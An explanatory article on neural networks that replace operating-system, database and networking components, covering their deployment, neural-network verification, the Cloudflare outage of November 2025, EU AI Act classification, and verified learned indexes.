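# Neural networks that replace operating-system, database and networking components, and how their safety requirements differ

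## What the components do and where neural networks have replaced them

Operating systems, databases and computer networks make many small decisions for the software that runs on them, such as which task to run next, where to look for a record and how fast to send data. For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote the rules for these decisions by hand. Since the late 2010s researchers, and more recently a few companies, have trained neural networks to make some of these decisions instead. A *learned component* is a trained model that does the work of a hand-written part of an operating system, database or network. Because the software that relies on it usually uses its answers without checking them, a learned component has to do more than perform well on average.

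An operating system divides one machine's hardware among the programs running on it. Its core, the kernel, chooses which waiting task runs on which processor core and moves tasks from busy cores to idle ones (CPU load balancing). The kernel and its supporting libraries allocate memory. The kernel also moves data between disk and memory, sometimes guessing which parts of a file a program will need and reading them before the program asks (file prefetching). When several disks hold the same data, a system that predicts one is about to be slow can send the request to another.

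A database stores records and answers queries about them. An index locates the record with a given key. A Bloom filter is a compact test of whether a key could be in a set, which lets the database avoid pointless searches. When a query combines several tables, the query optimiser chooses the order of the steps using estimates of how many rows each step will produce. Steps that produce few rows should usually come first.

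Similar decisions arise between machines. Congestion control sets each sender's rate so that the senders sharing a link do not overload it. Traffic engineering spreads data flows over the available paths, and packet classification matches each packet against a list of rules, such as a firewall's. A cluster scheduler assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. A video player picks the resolution, and so the bitrate, of the next few seconds of video.

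Most of these components use a *heuristic*, a hand-written rule that usually makes a good decision but isn't proven to make the best one. The classical index and Bloom filter are exceptions, since both come with exact guarantees. Linux's heuristic for prefetching file data, called readahead, fetches pages near the positions a program has recently read in a file. *PredictIO* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested readahead with 4,096 page reads per trial, arranged in runs of consecutive pages with a jump to a distant part of the file after each run. When the reads were fully sequential, nearly every page was already in memory when the program needed it. When the runs were short, few pages were, because readahead has to start over after each jump. A database that scans records in key order produces such jumps and could predict all of them, but the kernel has access only to the file positions.

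Other heuristics have worse failures. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that, after decades of refinement, an operating system may still take up to 500 milliseconds to allocate one large page of memory, or leave cores idle while tasks are waiting. Such failures are much of the case for trying alternatives to hand-written rules.

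### Small networks and how they learn

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a list of numbers as input and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training searches for parameter values that make the final output useful.

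IBM's Db2 database uses small neural networks to estimate how many rows a query will match. Finnie explains in *The Neural Networks Powering the Db2 AI Query Optimizer* that each table gets its own network, which covers between 2 and 20 columns. The input is two numbers per column, the lowest and highest values that the query allows. It passes through three layers of units to a single output between 0 and 1, the estimated share of the table's rows that match. Db2 multiplies this share by the number of rows in the table to get the row-count estimate. The smallest network has about 1,600 parameters and the largest about 9,600, while even a small language model has billions.

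Db2 trains these networks by *supervised learning*, in which every training example includes the right answer. The database takes a random sample of the table's rows, generates about a million combinations of conditions and counts how many sampled rows satisfy each. In Finnie's illustration, two of the seven sampled rows match, so the right answer is 2/7, or 0.2857. The training program repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Db2 holds back about a tenth of the examples to test the network on conditions that were not used in training. The whole process should take about a minute on one processor.

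The final test uses the squared error averaged over those held-out examples. This average can be tiny even when a few answers are far off, and nothing in the procedure limits the largest error. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that learned heuristics often lack a useful worst-case guarantee outside the conditions in which they were evaluated.

For some decisions, there is no right answer for a neural network to copy. For example, nobody can label the correct sending rate for each moment of a connection, because the effect of a rate shows up only later, in delays and lost packets. For these decisions, researchers use *reinforcement learning*. The neural network acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called a reward, for example for high throughput with little delay. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward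 is also normally a total over many steps, so it can be high despite a rare disaster.

*NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems built from learned components, groups six components by how they are trained. The index, Bloom filter and row-count estimator use supervised learning, while congestion control, cluster scheduling and video bitrate selection use reinforcement learning. Its congestion controllers have between 600 and 4,100 parameters, and its largest row-count network has 25 million. Most such networks are small because the surrounding system needs the answer fast, as Tan, Zhu and Guo explain in *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* (2021).

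### The components

The table lists thirteen components for which researchers have proposed a neural network. "Research" covers prototypes, simulations and tests on recorded workloads. "Production" means the model serves live users or ships in a product.

| Component | Old method | What the network predicts or chooses | First main proposal | Status, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | B-tree, a sorted search tree | Position of the record with a given key | Recursive model index, 2018 | Research |
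| Bloom filter | Array of bits set through hash functions | Whether a key is in the set | Learned Bloom filter, 2018 | Research |
| Row-count estimator | Column statistics plus simplifying assumptions | Number of rows a query step returns | MSCN, 2019 | Production at IBM and ByteDance, the latter mostly with non-neural models |
| Query optimiser | Search through plans with a cost formula | Running time of a candidate plan | Neo, 2019 | Mostly research |
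| Storage-latency predictor | Wait, then try another copy after a time limit | Whether a disk access will be fast or slow | LinnOS, 2020 | Research |
| File prefetching | Readahead | Type of access pattern, which sets how much to read ahead | KML, 2021 | Research |
| Memory allocation | Group objects by size | How long an object will stay in use | LLAMA, 2020 | Research |
| CPU load balancing | Compare the load of the cores at intervals | Whether to move a task to another core | MLLB, 2020 | Research |
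| Cluster scheduling | First come first served, or equal shares | Which task to run next | DeepRM, 2016; Decima, 2019 | Research; Google uses a non-neural model in production for a related prediction |
| Congestion control | Rules such as Cubic and BBR | Change in the sending rate | Aurora, 2019 | Large live trial at ByteDance |
| Traffic engineering | Hand-set thresholds and routes | Priority, rate and path of data flows | AuTO, 2018 | Research |
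| Packet classification | Decision tree from hand-tuned rules | How to build the decision tree | NeuroCuts, 2019 | Research |
| Video bitrate | Rules using buffered video and measured bandwidth | Resolution of the next video segment | Pensieve, 2017 | Research, largely in simulation |

The systems in the table differ in how much of the work the neural network does. Neo was meant to be a full query optimiser. In KML, the neural network only picks a readahead setting, and readahead still fetches the data. NeuroCuts uses its neural network to build a decision tree ahead of time, and the tree then sorts the packets, so no neural network runs while traffic flows.

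### How far deployment has gone

Lin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such networks were "not widely deployed in practice". They think a major reason is that developers cannot tell what a network has learned and so cannot rule out unexpected behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Judging by what companies have published, the statement still holds for most entries in the table, but no longer for all of them.

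The clear exception is row-count estimation. IBM previewed neural networks for this task in Db2 11.5, for non-production use only, and made them part of the product in version 12.1. *Significant Performance Improvements with AI Join Cardinality Estimates in Db2 version 12.1.3* (Strain, Tran and Ostan, 2025) describes their extension to queries that join tables. In IBM's own benchmark runs, the 99 queries of the standard TPC-DS benchmark took 17% less time in total, and on a second benchmark 4 of 22 queries ran 44 to 67% faster and none ran slower. These results don't show how many customers have turned the feature on. The old optimiser remains in the product and, according to IDUG's *The AI Query Optimizer Features in Db2 Version 12.1*, handles the conditions that the network cannot take as input, such as those containing expressions.

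ByteDance was using learned estimators in production before the NN4SysBench paper appeared. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCard*, report millions of estimates in the live clusters of the company's data warehouse. But the models that estimate row counts there are Bayesian networks, which store probabilities linking one column to another and are not neural networks. ByteDance's engineers rejected MSCN, the neural estimator in the table, because it needs a large log of past queries with their true row counts and may lose accuracy when the data change. They do use a neural network for the narrower job of estimating how many distinct values a column holds.

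Google's experience is similar. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts how much longer a virtual machine (a rented slice of a server) will keep running, so that the scheduler can place machines in a way that leaves whole servers free. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small yes-or-no trees, did better than neural networks and the other alternatives tested. The trees now run in the Borg scheduler across Google's whole fleet, with a median response time of 9 microseconds.

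The same paper shows with a calculation why a low error rate can mislead. Suppose a model mistakes a long-lived machine for a short-lived one 1% of the time, and the scheduler puts 70 supposedly short-lived machines on a server. The chance that at least one of them is long-lived is above 50%, and a single one keeps the server from emptying. Google therefore repeats the prediction while the machines run and adjusts later placements accordingly, an idea its engineers took from the memory allocator LLAMA.

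The best evidence for congestion control comes from a trial on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In *Grounding large language models as generalizable policies in network control*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted a compact language model to set sending rates. It ran for three weeks beside ByteDance's existing hand-written policy, with over 150,000 users on each side, and did better on all the company's key measures. The researchers project 3,145 fewer hours of stalled video per day across the platform. However, the language model handled only requests on poor connections, and a simple rule handled the rest. This saves computing time and limits how much traffic a bad decision could affect. Hand-written rules are still in use elsewhere. *CCAaaS* (2026), for example, lists a version of Cubic among the algorithms that Meta has developed and deployed on its congestion-control platform.

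Wu and colleagues tested their approach to video bitrate and cluster scheduling only in simulation. On a set of networks unlike its training data, GENET, an older kind of learned bitrate policy, scored 5.9% below a hand-written rule called MPC. *ReForge* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. A learned policy ranked first on each of the five families of network recordings that matched the training data, but that ranking did not hold across four other families. Such a difference between the training data and later inputs is called *distribution shift*.

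Reported uses of neural networks in the Linux kernel are almost all prototypes. Lu and colleagues still describe readahead as the main general-purpose prefetching mechanism. *LearnedCache* (2026) describes an experiment in which a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, chooses which file pages to drop from memory. Viacheslav Dubeyko (2026) proposed a machine-learning library for the kernel in February. He acknowledged that kernel code cannot directly use floating-point arithmetic, which these models need, and that training and running a model could slow the system down. Jonathan Corbet (2026) replied the same day, asking for "a real user for this facility". A paper from the following month, *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (2026), presents a proof of concept and leaves its use in real file systems to future work.

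Some developers avoid the problem by having a language model write the kernel policy in advance. In *Polymorph* (2026), an AI agent writes the policy once, along with a small program that adjusts the policy's settings every two seconds, and no language model runs after that. *MorphSched* (2026) describes a Linux framework that suits this approach, sched_ext, which lets developers load their own CPU scheduler into a running kernel. The kernel rejects invalid programs and can remove a scheduler if tasks stall. None of this ensures that the policy is good, but a person can read its code.

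Saxena and colleagues, drawing on talks with practitioners, give four reasons for the reluctance to use learned policies in kernels. A learned policy may make an unsafe decision. Its decisions are hard to explain or reproduce, and a malicious program might steer them. Running the model takes time at moments when the kernel has none to spare. Collecting training data inside a kernel is also difficult. In databases, the safety concern is that some queries will slow down, and it applies to any new method, learned or not. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) counts such slowdowns among the major obstacles to progress in industrial query optimisers, because a few slower queries can be enough to stop a method's adoption, however much it improves the average. Even for estimating row counts, where IBM and ByteDance have adopted learned methods, *Bespoke-Card* (2026) finds that classical estimators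 still predominate in production.

### What a verifier checks

Testing cannot fully settle the worry about unsafe decisions, since the possible inputs are far too many to try. *Neural network verification* is an attempt to settle it by proof. The developer first writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy for a stated set of inputs. The basic form is the *reachability specification*:

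for all x in X, f(x) is in Y.

Here f is the network, x an input, X the set of inputs the rule covers and Y the set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that takes the network and the specification and tries to decide whether the statement is true. If it is true, the verifier accepts, and the guarantee covers every input in X, including those nobody has tested. If it is false, the verifier rejects and returns a *counterexample*, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. In practice, the verifier may also run out of time before it can decide.

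A small example shows how a finite calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. Let r(z) be the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, and let the network be f(x) = r(x) − r(x − 1). The specification is that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, where X is the numbers from 0 to 2 and Y is the numbers from 0 to 1.5. The verifier first tracks only the range of each term. Since r(x) lies between 0 and 2 and r(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 2. This range extends outside Y, so it doesn't prove the specification. The verifier therefore splits X at 1. Below 1, the second term is zero and f(x) equals x. Above 1, f(x) is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The output therefore stays between 0 and 1, which is within Y, so the specification holds. If Y were the numbers from 0 to 0.9, the verifier could return x = 1 as a counterexample,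 because f(1) = 1.

Lin and colleagues use two verifiers, αβ-CROWN and Marabou. αβ-CROWN works roughly as in the toy case, bounding the outputs and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. Marabou turns the question into a system of constraints and searches for a solution. Both get slower as networks grow, because each unit that can be either zero or active is a possible split. Tan and colleagues say large networks take hours or even days to verify.

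Researchers have developed these tools largely on image classifiers and on one family of aircraft controllers. For an image classifier, the usual requirement is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one given input must not change the model's answer. If the network labels a photograph "cat", X is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than some small amount ε, and Y is the set of outputs in which "cat" has the highest score. The standard test sets are MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each proof covers only small changes to one picture, so every picture needs its own proof. The proof also doesn't show that the original label was correct. The requirement is defined around sample pictures because nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, the set of all images that show a cat.

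The aircraft controllers belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the networks take sensor readings, such as the distance, speed and heading of the aircraft and an intruder, and choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Each input is a physical quantity, so engineers can write a rule for a whole region of encounters without starting from a sample. One such rule is that the advisory must not be "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Here, X is a block of sensor readings and Y is every output that recommends one of the other four advisories.

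Learned components look more like the second case. Tan and colleagues argue that they are well suited to verification because they are small and their inputs and outputs have a plain meaning. For example, a learned index takes a key and returns a position, which should be close to the true one. They contrast these components with a network that recommends films to a new user, for which it is unclear what Y should contain.

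## Why a fault in these components reaches so many users

Verifying even a small neural network takes effort, which is easiest to justify where a fault would reach many people. The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 is a well-documented example. Cloudflare runs servers in hundreds of cities that handle traffic between websites and their visitors. The servers keep copies of the sites' content, filter out attacks and pass on the remaining requests. One faulty file, made for a machine-learning model, disrupted this traffic for about three hours.

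### The outage of 18 November 2025

Every request to Cloudflare goes through a program called the core proxy. One of the proxy's modules, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or an automated program sent it. Website owners can use the score to block bots. The model's inputs are traits of the request, called features, and the proxy reads the list of features from a file. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

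Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to the database that produces the file. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed the permissions so that users could see the details of some underlying tables, which they could already reach indirectly. The query behind the feature file asked for the columns of a table with a given name, without specifying the database. With the new permissions, it also found the underlying copies of the table and returned many features more than once. The model was using about 60 features, and the proxy had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which is hard to square with these numbers, since twice 60 is only 120.)

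Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the proxy at the time, and the two versions failed differently. The new one had no code to handle the error, so it crashed, and visitors to the affected sites got an error page. The old one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked bots would have blocked many human visitors too, while sites whose rules didn't use the score were unaffected.

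| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 to 11:28 | First failures |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem, and engineers start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two dependent services off the new proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new files |
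| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start of the outage. The diagnosis took two hours, partly because the fault came and went. Only some of the database's machines had the new permissions at first, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, shows the same pattern in its measurements, with a test of one site that could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. The engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, coincidentally went down too.

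The failure spread to other Cloudflare services. Workers KV, a data store that several Cloudflare products use, returned errors because requests to it pass through the proxy. Access, which handles logins to companies' internal applications, failed for most users. Turnstile, a test that distinguishes people from bots, did not load. Cloudflare's own login page uses Turnstile, so most customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage. Even requests that succeeded were slow, because the tools that record errors used so much processor time.

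From about 11:48, ThousandEyes observed some customers bypassing Cloudflare by changing their address records to send visitors straight to their own servers. The social network X did this at around 13:40 and became reachable again, but without Cloudflare's protection and from servers further away. The network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds.

### What Cloudflare changed

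On 5 December 2025 a second outage hit 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. A change to a security tool triggered this one. In both cases a configuration change reached the whole network within seconds, whereas new versions of Cloudflare's software went out in stages, with checks at each stage. The company focused a repair programme on this difference.

Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that the programme was complete. Most internal configuration changes now also go out gradually, and an automatic system monitors their effects and reverses any that cause trouble. If the proxy cannot read a new feature file, it should keep using the previous one or, if there is no usable previous file, let traffic through without a proper bot score. Some systems now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach customers on the free plan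 first. Engineers have emergency access to 18 key services, and more than 200 of them practised using it in April. A new coding rule bans the instruction that crashed the proxy.

Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That seems plausible, but it is the company's own estimate for a fault its engineers already understood.

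The outage is limited evidence about learned components. The error was in a database query, and ordinary code turned it into a crash; the model's predictions were not at fault. The model also did not replace a classic part of an operating system, database or network, as a learned index replaces a B-tree. The outage still shows how one fault can reach a great many users. When the data change, a learned component may need new parameters, and sending them to every machine can spread a bad file in the same way.

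### What makes a component critical

In November, the fault spread from product to product because other software depends on these components. Much of that spread was avoidable, since the proxy could have forwarded requests without a bot score. Cloudflare later concluded that it would have been more sensible to let traffic pass with a default score. A component is therefore most critical when the software that calls it cannot work without its output. If that output is missing, a video player can always choose a low resolution, but a database cannot make up a record's position and has to search for the record by a slower method.

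The number of people who share a component varies widely. ThousandEyes points out that a user might lose email, a project-management tool and a customer database at once, and only then discover that the three shared a supplier. A learned component reaches many users when a large operator runs it, as Google does with the model that predicts the lifetimes of virtual machines across its fleet. An index inside one firm's database serves only that firm and its customers.

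Running many copies is the usual protection against failure, but it works only if the copies fail independently. Suppose a service has ten servers, can run on any one of them, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. If each server's 1% chance of failing comes instead from a bad file that all ten load, the chance of losing all ten is also 1%, and adding servers doesn't lower it.

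Copies of a neural network have the same parameters, so the same input causes the same error in every copy. Copies often receive different inputs, which limits the harm. For example, a congestion controller's errors on satellite links do no harm to users on fibre. This protection weakens when inputs change everywhere at once, for instance after an update to a popular app. Using different software for the same job also helps only in part. Cloudflare's two proxies had different code, but both failed after reading the same bad file, although the old one did less damage.

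The outage provides less evidence about privilege, meaning how much of a machine a piece of code can affect. The bot module ran inside the proxy, so an error in the module was also an error in the proxy. Faults in kernel code are more serious because they can stop the whole machine, whereas the rest of the machine normally keeps running when an ordinary program crashes. But the harm a network's answers can do in the kernel also depends on what the network controls. A bad choice by KML, the file-prefetching system, only makes reading slower, while a model that decides which task runs next could leave a task waiting indefinitely.

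These components also make decisions too fast for people to review. At Cloudflare, an automated test raised the alarm within minutes of the first errors, but people needed about two more hours to be confident they knew what had triggered the errors. People can examine a model before its release and watch the early stages of a rollout. After that, assurance has to come from a proof made in advance or from software that checks the answers as they are produced and can switch to a conventional fallback component.

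These reasons apply equally to hand-written components, and the December outage happened without a faulty model. A component is critical because of its position in the system. A neural network that replaces a hand-written rule takes over that position, but it has neither the rule's years of use nor code that an engineer can read.

### Crashes and silent wrong answers

In November, the new proxy's crash did more damage than the old proxy's failure, but it was easier to notice. Error pages are simple to count, an automated test caught them, and customers could see that something was wrong and route around it. The old proxy gave bot scores of zero, which were wrong but harder to notice because zero is a valid score. Cloudflare's engineers still moved Workers KV and Access onto the old proxy during the emergency, because for many purposes a useless bot score is better than no service.

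That preference makes sense when the wrong answer matters little to whoever receives it, but it doesn't justify silent failures in general. A score of zero for all traffic is also unusually easy to detect, because a simple check on the spread of scores would reveal it. A learned component is more likely to give wrong answers on a small share of inputs and reasonable answers on the rest.

A fault in one of these components can be hard to see in the average response time. Suppose a storage system normally answers in 1 millisecond, but bad predictions make one request in 10,000 take 100 milliseconds. The average rises by only 1%, to about 1.01 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide. But if the system handles a billion requests a day, 100,000 of them take a hundred times longer than normal.

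Cloudflare's remedies only partly address this kind of fault. Keeping the previous file helps when the proxy cannot read the new one, but the proxy would still accept a readable file that made the scores slightly worse. A gradual rollout can catch more, if someone has chosen a measurement that reveals the fault. At Cloudflare, each team defines the measures of success and failure for its own service. A rise in error pages is an obvious choice, but it is harder to choose a measure for a congestion controller, because a needlessly slow sender looks much like a sender on a busy link.

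Silent faults also differ in their effects. If a database's estimate of how many rows a query step will return is wrong, the query may take far longer, but its result is still correct. If an index reports that an existing record is missing, the program that requested the record gets no sign of the error and may act on the wrong answer. For row estimates, it is enough to limit the slowdown, but an index must return the correct answer for every key.

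### Whether European law treats them as critical

European law uses the word "critical" differently. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 2 of the annex (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) includes AI systems intended as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure". It also covers safety components for road traffic and for the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

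The infrastructure part of this definition is broad. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, refers to a list in an earlier law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list includes internet exchange points, domain-name services, cloud computing, data centres, public communications networks and content delivery networks, which are Cloudflare's business. However, an AI system counts only if its user is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.

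"Safety component" is much narrower. According to recital 55, it is a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but the infrastructure can function without it. The Commission's example is an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and service efficiency. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

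The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one of these standards as published. Systems already in use on the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

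Most of this counts against treating a learned index or congestion controller as high-risk. Both are meant to make a system faster, and the draft guidelines expressly exclude AI systems that optimise a network or predict its load. The recital's definition also fits them poorly, because it was written for components that a system can run without, such as fire alarms, and databases and networks can't run without indexes and congestion control. Cloudflare's bot model would probably fall outside too, because the guidelines exclude systems used only for cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing for infrastructure operators, describes the test as "a narrow gateway".

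The case for including these components rests on Article 6(1b). If a hospital keeps its records in a cloud database, a learned index could fail to find a patient's recorded allergy. A congestion controller could cut the sending rate of an emergency call until nobody can understand the caller. Either failure could endanger a life, whatever the component was for. The guidelines also class a system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow. Like the traffic-light system, a congestion controller acts directly.

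This argument is weaker for a general-purpose product. Other programs, a doctor and perhaps a paper file stand between the index and the patient, and under the guidelines assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The guidelines also require direct protection of physical infrastructure, which neither a learned index nor a congestion controller provides. An ordinary version of either therefore very likely falls outside the category, but there is a serious argument that one built into an emergency-call system falls inside it. The guidelines are not binding and predate the July amendment, so this could change. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

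NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, regulates organisations rather than individual AI systems. It requires operators in listed sectors, including digital infrastructure, to manage the risks to their networks and information systems and to report significant incidents. An accidental loss of service can count as an incident. A cloud provider or telephone company under NIS2 would therefore have to manage the risks of a learned component, but the directive does not specify what an index must return or how a sending rate may change. Its reporting rules are meant for events such as an outage on the scale of Cloudflare's, whereas a model that delays one request in 10,000 might never cause an incident large enough to report.

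## Database indexes and Bloom filters

The main requirement for an index is that it finds every stored key, and for a Bloom filter, that it never reports a stored key as absent. Conventional versions of both meet these requirements by design. A neural network alone does not, so a learned version needs either a proof about the network or other software that corrects its errors.

### From the B-tree to the recursive model index

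A B-tree keeps sorted keys in small blocks called pages. The keys in the top page divide the whole range into sections, and each section has its own page one level down, which divides it further. A lookup compares the wanted key with those in the top page, follows the matching branch and repeats this until it reaches the record. If each page divides its section into 100 parts, the top page narrows 100 million records down to a million, the next page to 10,000 and the third to 100, and the fourth finds the record. The number of pages read per lookup grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a hundred times more data adds only one page. The tree rebalances itself after insertions, so this limit holds whatever the keys are.

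*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) argued that a B-tree already works like a predictive model, because it takes a key and predicts where the record is to within one page. Another model could do the same job if its error had a similar limit, and on regular data it could need much less computation. For example, if the keys are all the whole numbers from 1,000,000 to 1,999,999, a key's position is the key minus 1,000,000, which takes one subtraction however many records there are.

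Real keys are less regular, so the model has to estimate what share of the stored keys lies at or below a given key. Statisticians call the function that gives this share the cumulative distribution function, F. With N records, the predicted position p is:

p = F(key) × N.

Kraska and colleagues first tried a single neural network, with two layers of 32 units, on the timestamps of 200 million web-server requests. One prediction took about 80,000 nanoseconds, while a full B-tree traversal took about 300. Much of that time was overhead from general-purpose machine-learning software, which they could remove. Accuracy was also a problem, because F is smooth overall but irregular at the level of single records. A small network can narrow 100 million records down to thousands, but narrowing those to hundreds takes a much larger one.

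The *recursive model index* divides this work into stages. A first model roughly predicts the record's position, and the index uses that prediction only to choose a second model. Suppose there are 200 million records and 10,000 second-stage models. If the first model predicts position 50 million, a quarter of the way through, the index runs second-stage model number 2,500. That model was trained only on the keys that the first stage sends to it, about 20,000 on average, and it predicts the position more precisely. A binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, then finds the record near that position.

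To limit the search, the builder runs every stored key through the index after training and records the largest overestimate and underestimate of each second-stage model. Lookups search only within these limits. Because the limits were measured on every stored key, a lookup for any of those keys will find it. If a second-stage model's largest error exceeds a threshold, the builder can also replace that model with a B-tree. On very irregular data, B-trees would replace all the second-stage models, so the index would perform about as well as an ordinary B-tree.

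The gains were large on regular data and small on irregular data. For the longitudes of about 200 million map features, an index with 10,000 second-stage models took 98 nanoseconds per lookup and 0.15 megabytes of memory, while the fastest B-tree took 265 nanoseconds and 13 megabytes. For web-server timestamps, which reflect class schedules and holidays at a university, the same design took 222 nanoseconds and the B-tree took 260. For text keys, the basic versions were slower than the B-tree. A version with a search method adapted to the predictions took about 7% less time than the fastest B-tree, and one that replaced its least accurate models with B-trees took about 2% less. Neural networks had a limited role in these results, since the best second-stage models for the numeric keys were straight lines with two parameters each.

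Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, confirmed that well-tuned learned indexes can beat conventional ones on four real datasets. This result applies to read-only data held in memory. *ALEX* (2019), which presents a later learned index of the same name, notes that the original design does not support insertions, updates or deletions. Inserting a key shifts every later record by one position, so the recorded errors may no longer be correct.

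### Keys that are not in the database

Tan and colleagues give an example of what the recorded errors cover. The stored keys begin 2, 8, 14, at positions 0, 1 and 2. For key 8, the first model picks the right second-stage model, but that model predicts position 3 instead of 1. If the index searches two positions on either side of the prediction, it checks positions 1 to 5 and finds the key, but if it searches only one on either side, it checks 2 to 4 and reports that key 8 does not exist. The error bound, which Tan and colleagues call ε, must therefore be at least 2. The builder can discover this by testing the stored keys, because there is a finite number of them.

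Suppose a program looks up key 10, which is not in the database. The builder never ran 10 through the index, and the good prediction for 8 does not limit the prediction for 10, because a neural network's output can rise steeply and fall again between two neighbouring training points. If the index predicts position 9, a search of positions 7 to 11 finds no key 10, and the index reports it missing, which happens to be correct.

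The same prediction can do harm in a range query, which retrieves all records with keys between two limits. For keys from 10 to 20, the index has to find the first stored key that is 10 or more, which is 14 at position 2, and read forward from there. A search of positions 7 to 11 misses it. If the keys in those positions are all above 20, the query returns nothing, with no indication that a record is missing. An index can therefore pass the test on every stored key and find each one in a direct lookup, but still miss some of them in range queries.

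Monotonicity would close this gap. If the predicted position never falls as the key rises, the prediction for 10 must lie between the predictions for 8 and 14. Those two predictions are within ε of positions 1 and 2, so the prediction for 10 lies between 1 − ε and 2 + ε. The errors measured on stored keys therefore also limit the prediction for any absent key between two stored keys.

Kraska and colleagues knew of the problem and suggested either forcing the models to be monotonic or repairing the search. Because the records are in key order, the index can check its result by confirming that the key just before its starting point is smaller than the one sought. If the search ends at the edge of its range, the index can widen the range. Alternatively, it can use exponential search, which starts from the prediction and doubles its stride until it has passed the key. This takes only about 40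 comparisons even when the prediction is a million positions off.

An index with exponential search finds every stored key however bad its model is, which weakens the argument that an index needs a verified network. A proof can still show that a short search is enough for every possible key, so that no lookup is unexpectedly slow and the index can skip the extra checks. Tan and colleagues mention the alternatives only in a footnote, where they say these require extra effort.

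### Training until the proof succeeds

Tan and colleagues built Ouroboros to obtain such a proof. It trains a network and sends it to a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample key, Ouroboros works out the position that key would have if inserted, adds both to the training data, and trains again. The loop ends when a network passes verification or time runs out.

The specification has one entry for each stored key. For key 8 in the example, X is every number between 2 and 14, and Y is every position from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The entries overlap, so they cover the gaps between the keys. Each of the index's two stages needs its own specification. The first model must choose the correct second-stage model or one of its immediate neighbours. Each second-stage model must be accurate on its own share of the keys and on any keys from neighbouring shares that the first model could send to it.

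The 2021 test used 190,000 integers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 million. The first stage was a network with two layers of 16 units, and the second stage had ten linear models. The first-stage network passed immediately. The second-stage models started with an error bound of 100 positions, and Ouroboros raised a model's bound by 50 positions if it still failed after five retrainings.

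| Second-stage models | Retrainings | Final error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 6 each | 150 |
| 1 | 13 | 200 |

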